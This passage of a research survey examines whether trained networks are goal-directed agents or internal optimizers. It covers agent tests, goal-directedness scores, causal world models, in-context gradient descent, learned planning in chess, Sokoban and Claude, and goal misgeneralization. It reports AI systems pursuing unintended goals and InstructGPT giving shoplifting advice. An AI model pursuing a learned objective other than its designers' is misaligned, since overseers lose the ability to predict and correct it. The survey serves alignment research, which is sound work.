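Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to fit a pipe can block it completely, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. They therefore count a system as an agent if changing the effects of its actions would change how it acts. This test also works for a system with only two possible actions, whose behaviour is already so simple that describing it in terms of goals would not shorten the description.

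Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can set off left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse sets off right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.7$$

and if it sets off left, the chance is 0.3. Now change the ice so that the mouse slips with probability 0.75. This swaps the effects of the two actions, so setting off right now gives 0.3 and setting off left gives 0.7. A mouse that is after the cheese, and knows about the change, will set off left. Moving the cheese to the left with probability 0.9 would also make left the better choice, while making both changes would make right the better choice again.

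The mouse must have a chance to learn about the change. Kenton and colleagues distinguish lasting changes, which a system can take into account when it settles on a rule, from changes to a single trial after the rule is settled. If somebody moves the mouse to the left once, we learn nothing about its goal.

A system can also respond to a change without being an optimizer. A weathervane turns when the wind changes, but it would do so even if its direction affected nothing. So Kenton and colleagues also check whether the system stops responding when its actions have no effect. If the mouse lands on a random square whatever it does, it has no reason to respond to where the cheese is. A similar check shows what the mouse wants. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it stops adapting to the ice, so it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

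They prove that this procedure correctly identifies the agents and their goals under certain assumptions. The most demanding assumption is that every agent makes the best possible decision after every change. If that assumption doesn't hold, an agent that responds badly to a change may fail the test.

The test can also reveal influence that a system's designers didn't intend. Everitt and colleagues proposed scoring a recommendation system on the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would gain nothing by shifting those opinions. Kenton and colleagues consider a case where people's opinions respond differently to recommendations. If engineers had fitted the user model to past clicks, its predictions would change, and so would the recommendations. On this reading of the proposal, the system would still be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

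### Whether the agent is the model or its training

Suppose three programs take the mouse's place, and all three go to the right before the swap. The first is a fixed rule that always goes right, and after the swap it gets the cheese only 30% of the time. The second is a frozen network that reads a gauge of how slippery the ice is, and it learned in training to go left when a slip is likely. After the swap it goes left and gets the cheese 70% of the time, although its weights haven't changed. The third keeps going right at first, but goes left after engineers retrain it on the new ice.

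The fixed rule fails the test and the frozen network passes. The retrained program passes only if we count the retraining as part of the system. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about a thermostat whose heater has been converted into a cooler. The thermostat will still turn it on in cold weather, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the conversion. They therefore count the thermostat as an agent only when it is taken together with its design process. They say the same of most policies learned by reinforcement learning, where the training process is an agent but the frozen policy generally is not.

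The network with the gauge is an exception for this change. But if the gauge jams, the network will go right again and get the cheese 30% of the time. A different frozen network could use a record of its recent attempts instead of a gauge. Suppose it initially assigns a 1% probability to a swap. Each failure on the right multiplies the odds of a swap by $0.7/0.3$, and each success divides them by the same amount, so the network turns left once its failures outnumber its successes by six. This is in-context learning, and its speed depends on the initial 1% probability, which the network learned in training. A network whose training never included a swap might need far more failures before turning left, or might never do so.

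One complication is that, in one sense, the frozen network's rule hasn't changed. It still turns the same gauge reading into the same direction. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define an agent as a map $\Gamma$ that takes each possible shift $\sigma$ in the environment to a policy $\pi_\sigma$. This avoids the problem because the map can stay fixed while the policy changes. In their example, a program answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements, and then learns that the wind gauge has jammed at "no wind". A capable program stops repeating the reading and works out the likely wind from the other measurements.

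Under this definition, choosing between the model and its training means choosing which map to test. The frozen network is one map, and the network plus its engineers is another. Someone who deploys a model without further training should test the frozen map, since the engineers' ability to retrain it won't help while it is running. But the definition counts almost anything as an agent, even the fixed rule, which maps every shift to "go right". Friedl and colleagues call a map robustly capable if it returns the best policy under every shift, and this property separates the network from the fixed rule.

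### Measuring goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes-or-no answer. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) instead propose a score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), for how well one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it is optimizing some utility function.

To calculate it, choose a utility function $U$. For each average utility that some policy could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond that level of competence. Call the resulting family of policies $\Pi_U$. Then take the member of the family that best predicts the observed policy $\pi$, and subtract what a uniform guess would have achieved:

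$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\hat\pi\in\Pi_U}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D\left(\log\hat\pi(D\mid \mathbf{pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

Here $D$ runs over the system's decisions, $\mathbf{pa}_D$ is the information available for each one and $|D|$ is the number of options.

In a version of the mouse example without ice, the mouse sees which side the cheese is on and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8, with an average log-probability of $0.8\ln0.8+0.2\ln0.2\approx-0.50$. A uniform guess gets $\ln0.5\approx-0.69$, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. The score is also 0 if the system's actions cannot affect the utility, and doubling every utility does not change the score.

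A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give such policies a negative score instead. The choice matters if the environment changes so that each movement carries the mouse the opposite way. A mouse that still sets off towards the cheese every time will never get any, but it will still score 0.69 unless such policies are scored negatively.

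Calculating the score over both conditions together can distinguish a habit from the pursuit of a goal. If ordinary and swapped trials are equally common, a mouse that always sets off towards the cheese gets it half the time, which is no better than chance, so its score drops to 0. A mouse that reverses direction in the swapped trials still scores 0.69. A habit can look like the pursuit of a goal if the calculation includes only environments where the habit works.

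When the utility function is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search a class of functions for the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. The class has to be narrow enough to exclude functions invented to fit that behaviour, like the bottle cap's. Otherwise, any system that behaves consistently will get the top score.

### What doing well under every shift requires

A system that passes these tests in many environments must have learned something about how those environments work. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a precise version of this claim, about causal models, in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. A causal model represents which variables affect which, so unlike correlations alone, it determines what would happen if someone forced one of them to take a given value.

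Their result uses regret, the expected utility that a system loses compared with the best policy. Suppose that for every shift $\sigma$ in a large set, the system's policy $\pi_\sigma$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U]\;\geq\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U]-\delta$$

where $\pi^*_\sigma$ is the best policy after that shift. Then, in almost all environments that meet the assumptions below, the system's policies determine an approximate causal model of every variable that affects the utility. At $\delta=0$ the model is exact. For small $\delta$, the error in its probabilities grows in proportion to $\delta$, and the model may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that anyone with an accurate enough causal model can work out low-regret policies for such shifts.

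The proof recovers the model by watching where the system's decisions change. For example, a program decides whether its owner should take an umbrella. Taking it is worth 1 more than leaving it if it rains, and 1 less if it stays dry. We want to know the chance of rain, $r$, when a plane seeds the clouds. We tell the program that the plane will seed the clouds with probability $q$, and that otherwise the day is certain to be dry. The average gain from taking the umbrella is then

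$$q(2r-1)-(1-q)=2qr-1$$

so an optimal program starts recommending the umbrella when $q$ passes $1/(2r)$. If it switches at $q=0.625$, then $r$ must be 0.8.

Next, we do the same with seeding prevented, adding days of certain rain in place of dry ones if the program would otherwise never recommend the umbrella. If the chance of rain comes out lower than 0.8, seeding causes rain. If it also comes out at 0.8, seeding has no effect, and any correlation between seeding and rain in ordinary weather needs another explanation, such as pilots choosing cloudy days. Richens and Everitt repeat this kind of step for every variable that matters.

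If the program's regret can be as high as 0.08, it could switch anywhere between about $q=0.575$ and $q=0.675$. We could then say only that $r$ is between about 0.74 and 0.87.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The set of shifts includes every local change to every environment variable (such as fixing its value, or altering it by a rule that ignores the other variables) and every random mixture of such changes.
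- The system's decision doesn't affect the environment variables that its utility depends on. This holds for a program that labels pictures but not for most robots. Richens and Everitt expect that they could drop this assumption.
- No single policy is best in every environment, or there would be nothing to adapt to.
- We know the utility function, and it stays the same throughout.

"Almost all" excludes environments where the numbers coincide exactly, such as those where one variable affects the spread of a payoff but never its average. The proof also assumes that the system is told which shift has happened. This makes the theorem stronger, because a system that copes without being told would also cope if it were told.

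The theorem also limits what training can achieve. Data on seeding and rain may show a strong correlation without showing whether one causes the other. Unless something else in the data or the training method reveals the causal relationship, no amount of such data will guarantee that a model does well under every shift.

But the causal model in the theorem is information contained in the system's policies, and it need not be a separate part of the system. A table listing the best policy for every shift would also contain this information, so even if a network followed the best policy under every shift, that would not show it is an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

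### Varying the goal instead of the environment

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. They consider an agent that can carry out instructions with up to $n$ steps, and whose chance of success is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. They prove that its choices reveal the probability $P$ that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

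$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P=0.5$ and $n=51$, the error is at most 0.1 if the agent always does as well as possible, and at most about 0.14 if it is half as likely to succeed as that. For the less reliable agent with $n=501$, the error is at most about 0.045. Even an agent that often fails must therefore have learned a lot about its environment if it can still do long tasks.

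The proof relies on either-or goals. If a robot has to repair a machine or else find an engineer, its choice shows which is more likely to succeed. Giving it many such goals narrows down the probabilities. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action doesn't need to know the probabilities, and Richens and colleagues prove that its choices may reveal nothing about them.

The theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent can fully observe, in which every state is reachable from every other and the probabilities never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random. Richens and colleagues also show that adapting to new environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals. A model that can follow many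 different instructions in familiar conditions may therefore still lack the knowledge to cope with a distribution shift.

### What a failed or partial test can tell us

Richens and colleagues relate goals, environments and behaviour through three methods, each of which works out one from the other two. Planning works out behaviour from an environment and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning works out the goal from behaviour and an environment, and their own method works out the environment from behaviour and a goal. If a mouse starts setting off left, someone who knows about the swapped ice can conclude that it still wants the cheese on the right, while someone who doesn't might conclude that its goal has changed.

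We usually don't know a trained model's goal, and we may not know whether the goal stayed the same across the shift. Richens and Everitt leave changes of utility out of their theorem. A model that adapts skilfully in pursuit of the wrong goal, as in goal misgeneralization, would have high regret on the intended utility, so a tester who looked only at that utility would conclude that the model had failed to adapt. As with the ants, it is better to compare several candidate goals that predict different responses.

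A failed test is also weak evidence that a system has no goal. The system may not have noticed the change, may be unable to work out a better action, or may have a goal that the change doesn't affect. For example, a mouse that likes the right-hand side for its own sake has no reason to respond when the cheese moves.

Real models also do well under some shifts and badly under others, so they don't meet the conditions of either theorem. Richens and Everitt expect a system robust to fewer shifts would still reveal part of the causal model. Richens and colleagues tested something similar in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents, but the researchers' method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error. As the agents learned to handle longer goals,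 the error shrank at about the rate the theorem predicts.

That is encouraging, but the agents performed well on average on long goals, and the environment was tiny and never changed. Friedl and colleagues note that the distributions available for training are usually a small part of the possible ones. If a model adapts when someone swaps the effects of its actions and tells it so in the prompt, that therefore supports calling it an agent for that kind of change, but doesn't show what it will do if the swap happens without warning.

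## Have optimization algorithms been found inside trained networks?

Researchers have found small networks that carry out steps of gradient descent while they run, and game-playing networks that represent moves they will make later. Neither finding shows that a network is an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires both a search and an explicitly represented objective. A network can represent its next few moves without comparing alternatives, and it can reduce an error without storing a formula for that error.

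### Gradient descent in a single layer

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proposed that transformers learn from examples in a prompt by running gradient descent internally. Suppose the prompt contains $N$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with its right answer $y_i$, followed by a new input $x$. The right answers are the inputs multiplied by an unknown slope $w$. One way to estimate the slope is gradient descent on half the mean squared error:

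$$L(w)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w x_i-y_i)^2$$

Starting from a slope of 0, one step of size $\eta$ gives a slope of $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$. Multiplying this by the new input gives the prediction

$$\hat y=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\,(x_i x)$$

A single attention layer can calculate the same thing. It compares the new input with each example, here by multiplying them to get $x_i x$. It then adds up the examples' answers, weighting each one by the result of its comparison. The factor $\eta/N$ is built into the layer's weights. (This is "linear" attention, which leaves out the softmax, a step in standard attention that makes the weights on the examples add up to 1.)

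For example, take the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new input of 3 and a step size of 0.4. The layer multiplies each point's input by the new input, which gives $1\times3=3$ and $2\times3=6$. The sum of the answers weighted by these products is $2\times3+4\times6=30$, and multiplying by $0.4/2$ gives a prediction of 6 without explicitly computing a slope. Gradient descent computes a slope of $0.2\times(2\times1+4\times2)=2$, which fits both points exactly, so it also predicts 6.

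This shows only that suitable weights exist. To test whether training produces them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a layer on a stream of random problems, each with its own linear rule and typically ten examples. The trained layer made almost the same predictions as one gradient step with the best step size. After a simple rescaling, its weights also matched the ones they had worked out by hand. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) later proved that on linear regression data, the best possible layer of this kind performs one gradient step.

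Networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent run for one step per layer. Their behaviour matched a variant that also transforms the inputs between steps to speed up the descent.

### The same algorithm on different inputs

Now give the layer the points (2, 4) and (4, 8). The true slope is still 2, but the step gives

$$0.2\times(4\times2+8\times4)=8$$

The layer still takes a gradient step on the squared error of the examples it is given, but the step is too long. If the true slope is $w^*$ and $m$ is the mean of the squared inputs, one step from zero gives a slope of $\eta m w^*$, so the step size is right only if $\eta=1/m$. The correct step size was 0.4 for the old inputs, where $m$ is 2.5, but is 0.1 for the new ones, where $m$ is 10. Running the layer again makes the error worse, because the slope goes from 8 to −16.

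The layer still computes the correct slope if the rule changes but the inputs don't. With the points (1, 5) and (2, 10), one step gives a slope of $0.2\times(5\times1+10\times2)=5$, which is again exact. The layer can therefore handle concept shift if the prompt contains examples of the new answers, but it can fail under covariate shift even if the rule stays the same.

von Oswald and colleagues tested their trained networks in a similar way. They had trained the networks on inputs between −1 and 1, and then widened the range. The single layer got worse quickly, and so did gradient descent with its step size tuned to the old range, by the same amount. The agreement also held for inputs from several distributions that the networks had never met, although it was weaker for deeper networks far from the training range.

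These tests are better evidence about the mechanism than accuracy on familiar problems. Many different methods could get familiar problems right, but two different methods are less likely to go wrong in the same way on unfamiliar ones. When the layer fails, it has the same objective as before but has become bad at reducing it. This is not goal misgeneralization, because the layer has not become competent at something else.

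### Networks trained only to predict what comes next

The 2022 networks were trained on sets of examples with answers, whereas language models are mainly trained to predict the next token. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, therefore trained transformers to predict the next item in artificial sequences. In the simplest sequences, each item was a list of numbers, calculated by multiplying the previous item by a matrix and adding some noise. Every sequence had a new random matrix, so memorising one would not help with the next.

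They proposed that after seeing $t$ items, $s_1$ to $s_t$, the network reduces

$$L_t(\Phi)=\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\tfrac12\,\lVert s_{t'+1}-\Phi s_{t'}\rVert^2$$

where $\Phi$ is an estimate of the matrix that exists only in the network's activity. They called this the mesa-objective. Unlike the training objective, which averages over many sequences, it concerns only the sequence in the prompt.

The evidence is strongest for simplified networks. A single linear attention layer learned to perform one gradient step almost exactly. In deeper linear networks, a formula with 16 numbers could replace the 3,200 parameters of each attention head with almost no loss of accuracy.

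The evidence for standard transformers is less direct. The first layer learned to copy each item next to the one after it, which creates the pairs used in the mesa-objective. Von Oswald and colleagues also trained probes, simple models that read some quantity from a network's internal activity. The probes predicted the next item more accurately from later layers, as expected if each layer improved the estimate. As prompts got longer, the networks' errors also fell in almost the same way as the proposed algorithm's. These results are consistent with gradual optimization, but another method that improved its predictions from layer to layer could produce similar results.

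They then gave the frozen networks a different task, ordinary regression problems written as a sequence of inputs, each followed by its answer. The networks' predictions improved with more examples, so the learned algorithm was useful beyond the task the networks were trained on. But it did worse than it could have, because the first layer still paired every item with its neighbour.

For example, suppose the rule is "double the input" and the prompt is 1, 2, −1, −2. The real examples are 1 → 2 and −1 → −2, but the network also learns from 2 → −1, which is an answer followed by an unrelated input. The slope that best fits all three pairs is

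$$\frac{1\times2+2\times(-1)+(-1)\times(-2)}{1^2+2^2+(-1)^2}=\frac13$$

instead of 2. The networks did much better when von Oswald and colleagues trained a special separator token to go between the examples, without changing the other weights.

This is a small, harmless case of a learned objective differing from the one people want. In training, every pair of neighbours followed the rule, so it made sense to learn from all of them. In the regression problems, only some pairs follow it, but the network still fits them all.

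### Evidence against gradient descent in language models

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), Shen, Mishra and Khashabi pointed out that a transformer's ability to simulate gradient descent doesn't show that real language models do so. They compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMa-7B, a language model trained on ordinary text.

Plain gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference. LLaMa's predictions, however, changed noticeably when the same eight examples appeared in a different order. Stochastic gradient descent and Adam can be sensitive to order too, but LLaMa's in-context learning was significantly more sensitive.

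Shen and colleagues also took up to eight examples at a time from each of four classification datasets, and either put them in the prompt or used them to fine-tune the model. They then compared the ten most probable tokens under each method. These lists agreed less than the lists from two prompts with the same examples in different orders. On a dataset of news topics, fine-tuning on eight examples gave an accuracy of 42%, and fine-tuning on 512 gave 69%. Over the four datasets, fine-tuning needed many more examples to do about as well as in-context learning. Shen and colleagues suggest that the prompt may help the model recognise a task it has already learned.

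Their argument from the weights is less convincing. At LLaMa's size, two of the matrices in the hand-built layer would be over 99.99% zeros, while LLaMa's matrices have far fewer values near zero. But von Oswald and colleagues had noted that only certain products of the matrices need to match those in the hand-built layer. The difference in zeros therefore doesn't rule out a match, because two matrices with few zeros can have a product with many.

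The comparison with fine-tuning also doesn't settle whether gradient descent happens inside the model. Fine-tuning changes LLaMa's own weights, while the 2022 hypothesis concerns a much smaller model that exists only in the network's activity. Shen and colleagues tried to approximate this by fine-tuning a single matrix in a middle or deep layer, but they could not feasibly test every part of the network. Their results are good evidence that in-context learning is not equivalent to ordinary fine-tuning, but weaker evidence against some gradient-like process in part of the network. They call the equivalence an open hypothesis.

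### Does reducing a regression error make a mesa-optimizer?

Von Oswald and colleagues wrote in 2022 that trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers", and people interested in AI safety argued online about whether the term fitted. One defended it, arguing that the networks run an optimization algorithm on a particular objective, much as Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires. Another replied that the danger of mesa-optimizers comes from objectives that concern consequences in the world, and that a network that internally minimises $(x^2-2)^2$ is no threat to anyone.

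The defender answered that if only systems that seek power over the world counted as optimizers, the gradient descent that trains neural networks would not be one either. The critic said he did not deny that these things were optimizers and was claiming only that most functions are perfectly safe to optimize. By this point they no longer disagreed about the networks. Finding an optimization algorithm in a transformer, as in the computer that solves linear programs, is not evidence that it plans to achieve anything.

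Another objection was that the layers cannot change their objective. A general optimization program accepts any function and calculates its gradient, but these layers apply one fixed formula, which happens to be the gradient step for squared error. Minimizing absolute error would require a different formula. The critic argued that unless an optimizer must be able to change its objective, any program counts as one, because someone can invent an objective for it, as with the bottle cap.

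A supporter of the paper agreed that it makes sense to require a search that people can redirect, but asked what counts as redirecting it. A network might switch between three objectives depending on its prompt, or it might switch only after someone edited one of its parameters. It is unclear how much of a circuit someone could edit before it became a different circuit. The supporter suspected that there is no sharp cutoff.

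The requirement seems too strong as a test of whether something optimizes at all, because the one-line program for $1/\sqrt{x}$ would also fail it. But the critic is right that these layers have no separate representation of an objective.

With a single layer, it isn't clear which objective the formula serves. Starting from a slope of 0, a gradient step to reduce squared error adds $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$ to the slope, and so does a gradient step to maximise the average product of the prediction and the right answer. The updates first differ at the second step, when the squared-error correction is smaller because the predictions have improved, whereas the other objective would keep increasing the slope for ever. The case for saying that a network reduces squared error is therefore much stronger if it has several layers than if it has one.

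### Looking ahead in chess

Planning is closer to what Hubinger and colleagues had in mind. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a hand-written search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network chooses a move in a single pass and was trained on the results of searches by an earlier version of the engine.

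"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a smaller version did not. These puzzles were likely to need thinking ahead. Each solution begins with the player's winning move, the opponent's reply and the player's second move.

Leela's network keeps separate internal activity for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can test the squares one at a time. Jenner and colleagues first ran the network on a slightly altered board, for example with one piece missing. They chose alterations that greatly changed Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. Then they ran the network on the original board and replaced the activity for one square with its activity from the altered board. If Leela's output changed a lot, it had depended on information stored in that square's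 activity.

In one of the middle layers, doing this to the square where the player's *second* move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a 50% chance into 13%. Apart from the altered square and the square where the first move would land, doing this to the most influential other square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

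They also found an attention head that often carries information from the second move's square back to the first move's. Setting the number for this link to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could predict the player's second move with 92% accuracy. Probes trained on a network with random weights found the square where that move lands with 15% accuracy.

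The interventions are strong evidence that the network uses information about a later move to choose its first one, at least in difficult positions that it solves correctly. They don't show that it searches, because Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several. The network also estimates the chances of winning, but nobody had shown that it uses this estimate to choose between lines. The researchers also did not test the network on an unfamiliar kind of chess, such as a game with altered rules.

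Two papers followed this up in 2025. In one of them, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz reported that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly between positions. Cruz also found evidence that the network considers several sequences of moves. That is part of a search, but the network would also have to choose between the sequences by how well they score.

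*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", to find out whether the look-ahead fails there or is overridden. It concludes that learned priors (roughly, habits from training) override the look-ahead. If so, researchers who find a planning mechanism in a network also need to know when it determines the output before they can predict what the network will do.

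### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a warehouse until each one stands on a target. The player can't pull, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues studied a recurrent network with 1.29 million parameters that had learned the game by reinforcement learning. A recurrent network carries internal activity over from one step of the game to the next.

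A plan is a sequence of future actions. A search generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and picks the best. A network could therefore follow a plan without comparing it with any others.

A probe of the network's internal activity predicted which way the network would later push a box from each square, and it got over 90% of these pushes right 50 steps in advance. To test whether the network used this information, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the activity so that the probe indicated a different direction. The box then went in the new direction 49.3% of the time on average. Many of the failures involved directions that would have trapped the box. At least one of the three alternative directions worked 82.5% of the time.

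The plan also improved with time. Six extra steps of computation at the start of a level, with the player standing still, increased the success rate by 4.7%. Without these steps, the network sometimes made the player walk in a circle before touching a box, even though every step lowered the score. Its plans improved faster during these circles, and the extra steps at the start eliminated about three quarters of the early ones. The circles therefore seem to give the network time to finish its plan.

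This could result from a search or from gradually improving a single plan. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for an internal value attached to each plan and did not find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search by their definition.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same type of network and were more willing to call what it does a search. They also changed its behaviour by editing its plans on 200 simple, handmade levels. They found that the network began forming plans at the same point in training as it began to benefit from extra computation. The way it formed plans strongly resembled a bidirectional search, which works forwards from the start and backwards from the goal until the two meet.

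Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out part of the mechanism. Certain parts of the network's internal activity each represent a direction, and high activity at a square means that a box there will move in that direction. The network's weights extend these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, while obstacles produce negative values. To extend the paths, the weights have to represent how each push changes a box's position, which is part of a model of the game.

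This supports Bush and colleagues' description of how the plans grow, but it doesn't show that the network scores whole plans against one another. The targets clearly guide the plan, since the paths start from them, but representing where the boxes should go is different from having a rule for scoring each plan.

The network had trained on levels of 10 by 10 squares with four boxes, and the 2024 study also tested it on different kinds of levels. The network's output layer could not accept larger grids, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with simple probes and left the rest of the network unchanged. The modified network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions, and 221 of 486 levels that fit within the original size. The largest levels it solved had three to four times the area of the training levels and three to four times as many boxes.

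It is hard to say how much of the drop came from the network's planning, because the replacement chose the same action as the original output layer only 77.9% of the time on a set of familiar levels, and the larger levels may also have been harder. In a simpler test with long zigzag corridors, the network solved every one up to 15 by 15 squares but none larger, however much extra time it had to compute. An ordinary search program could solve a longer corridor by running for longer. The planning therefore works beyond the training levels, but something in the network limits how far.

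### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Language models write one token at a time, but they may prepare for a later one. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic (2025) studied how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. In one example, the first line ended with "grab it". Before the model began the second line, the researchers found internal activity that represented "rabbit" and "habit", two possible rhymes. The model then wrote a line ending in "rabbit".

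When researchers suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended with "habit" instead. When they inserted activity for "green", it wrote a different line that led up to "green". The chosen word therefore influenced the words before it, which would not happen if the model selected a rhyme only at the end of the line.

This shows that the model used information about a future word. The two candidates are also some evidence that it considers alternatives, as in Cruz's results for chess. But a strong association between "grab it" and its rhymes could bring up both candidates without any search. To show that the model was optimizing, researchers would have to find something that scores the candidates, then change the scores and see the model choose a different word.

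## Does a trained system keep one objective when its environment changes?

Some trained agents keep seeking the same kind of object in mazes unlike any they trained in, though it may be the wrong kind. But changing a label at the top of the prompt makes some language models behave quite differently. This difference matters because several arguments about dangerous AI assume that a system keeps one objective from training into use.

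### Moving the coin

The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin worth 10 points. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on varied levels that always had the coin at the right end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

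The coin did influence the agents somewhat. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would collect the coin by accident if it were invisible, and the real agents collected it more often than that. Agents did much better when the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels.

A little variety in training helped less in a second game, where a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. A mouse that had always found the cheese in the top right corner went there even when the cheese was elsewhere. When the cheese's position varied within a small region near the corner during training, the mouse still relied on location, until the region was quite large. In another version, the mouse learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which was a mistake only if its designers cared about shape rather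 than colour.

Langosco and colleagues count a low score in a new environment as goal misgeneralization only if the agent still acts capably towards some other goal. They define "acts capably" using Orseau and colleagues' comparison between agents and devices. In a small grid world, this test gave a probability above 0.999 that a route to the goal's old position came from an agent, but only about 0.07 for a policy that got stuck when it started from a new position. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that Langosco and colleagues never define how low a score has to be to count as bad.

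### Keys, chests and useless targets

Barnett, who described the key-seeking network mentioned earlier, also suggested a game in which each key opens one chest and the agent scores only for opening chests. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the corner of the screen that displayed the keys it already had.

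*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses some mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, and others with 10 keys and 3 chests. In the mazes with 3 keys, an agent that values keys for their own sake does nearly as well as one that values only chests, because each key can open a chest. In the mazes with 10 keys, seven keys are useless, and the detours to fetch them delay the agent in opening chests. An agent's performance therefore helps show which goal it has mainly in the mazes with 10 keys.

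An agent can also keep pursuing a means instead of the end because its reward is wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses a 2018 experiment with the game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must cross a ladder to get a key. A learned model rewarded the agent for getting close to success as well as for success itself, so the agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Its reward encouraged this behavior, whereas the agent in keys and chests had never received a reward for a key.

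Language models can show a similar attraction without any training on the game. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested one in a grid world where it sometimes needed a key to open a door. The agent handled this reliably, but when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the useless key still affected its behaviour. They conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in its prompt.

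### Other kinds of system and shift

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. Under its definition, a model misgeneralizes its goal if it is still capable of the intended task in a new setting but behaves in a way that fits a different goal. "Capable" means that engineers could tune the model to do the task quickly compared with training it from scratch. The definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally.

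Shah and colleagues' clearest example is an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, a partner sometimes showed it the order. The researchers then paired it with a partner that always went in a wrong order. The agent followed this partner and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could see its score falling. When they turned its view upside down instead, it got stuck, which they count as a failure of capability.

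In another game, an agent collected apples while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields for protection. Agents trained in 25-step games almost always had monsters around. In 200-step games, they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, so they collected fewer apples. Agents trained for 100 steps did not make this mistake.

The language model Gopher failed in a similar way with frozen weights. Its prompt contained ten worked examples of sums with two unknown letters, each showing a request for the letters' values before the answer. Gopher handled sums with one or three unknowns, but it produced the question "What's 6?" when given $6+2$, which has no unknowns.

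Shah and colleagues are unsure whether their last example, in which the language model InstructGPT gave advice on stealing from a grocery store, shows the failure. The people who rated its answers in training had instructions to put helpfulness first, so the training signal may have favoured such advice. Shah and colleagues also say that they designed many of their examples to show the failure, and that these are therefore weak evidence of how common it is.

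### Why training data cannot settle the objective

Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a simple CoinRun level and can go left or right. Its designers reward it for reaching the coin. The table compares the designers' objective with an alternative.

| Position of the coin | Action | Score for "reach the coin" | Score for "reach the right-hand end" |
|---|---|---|---|
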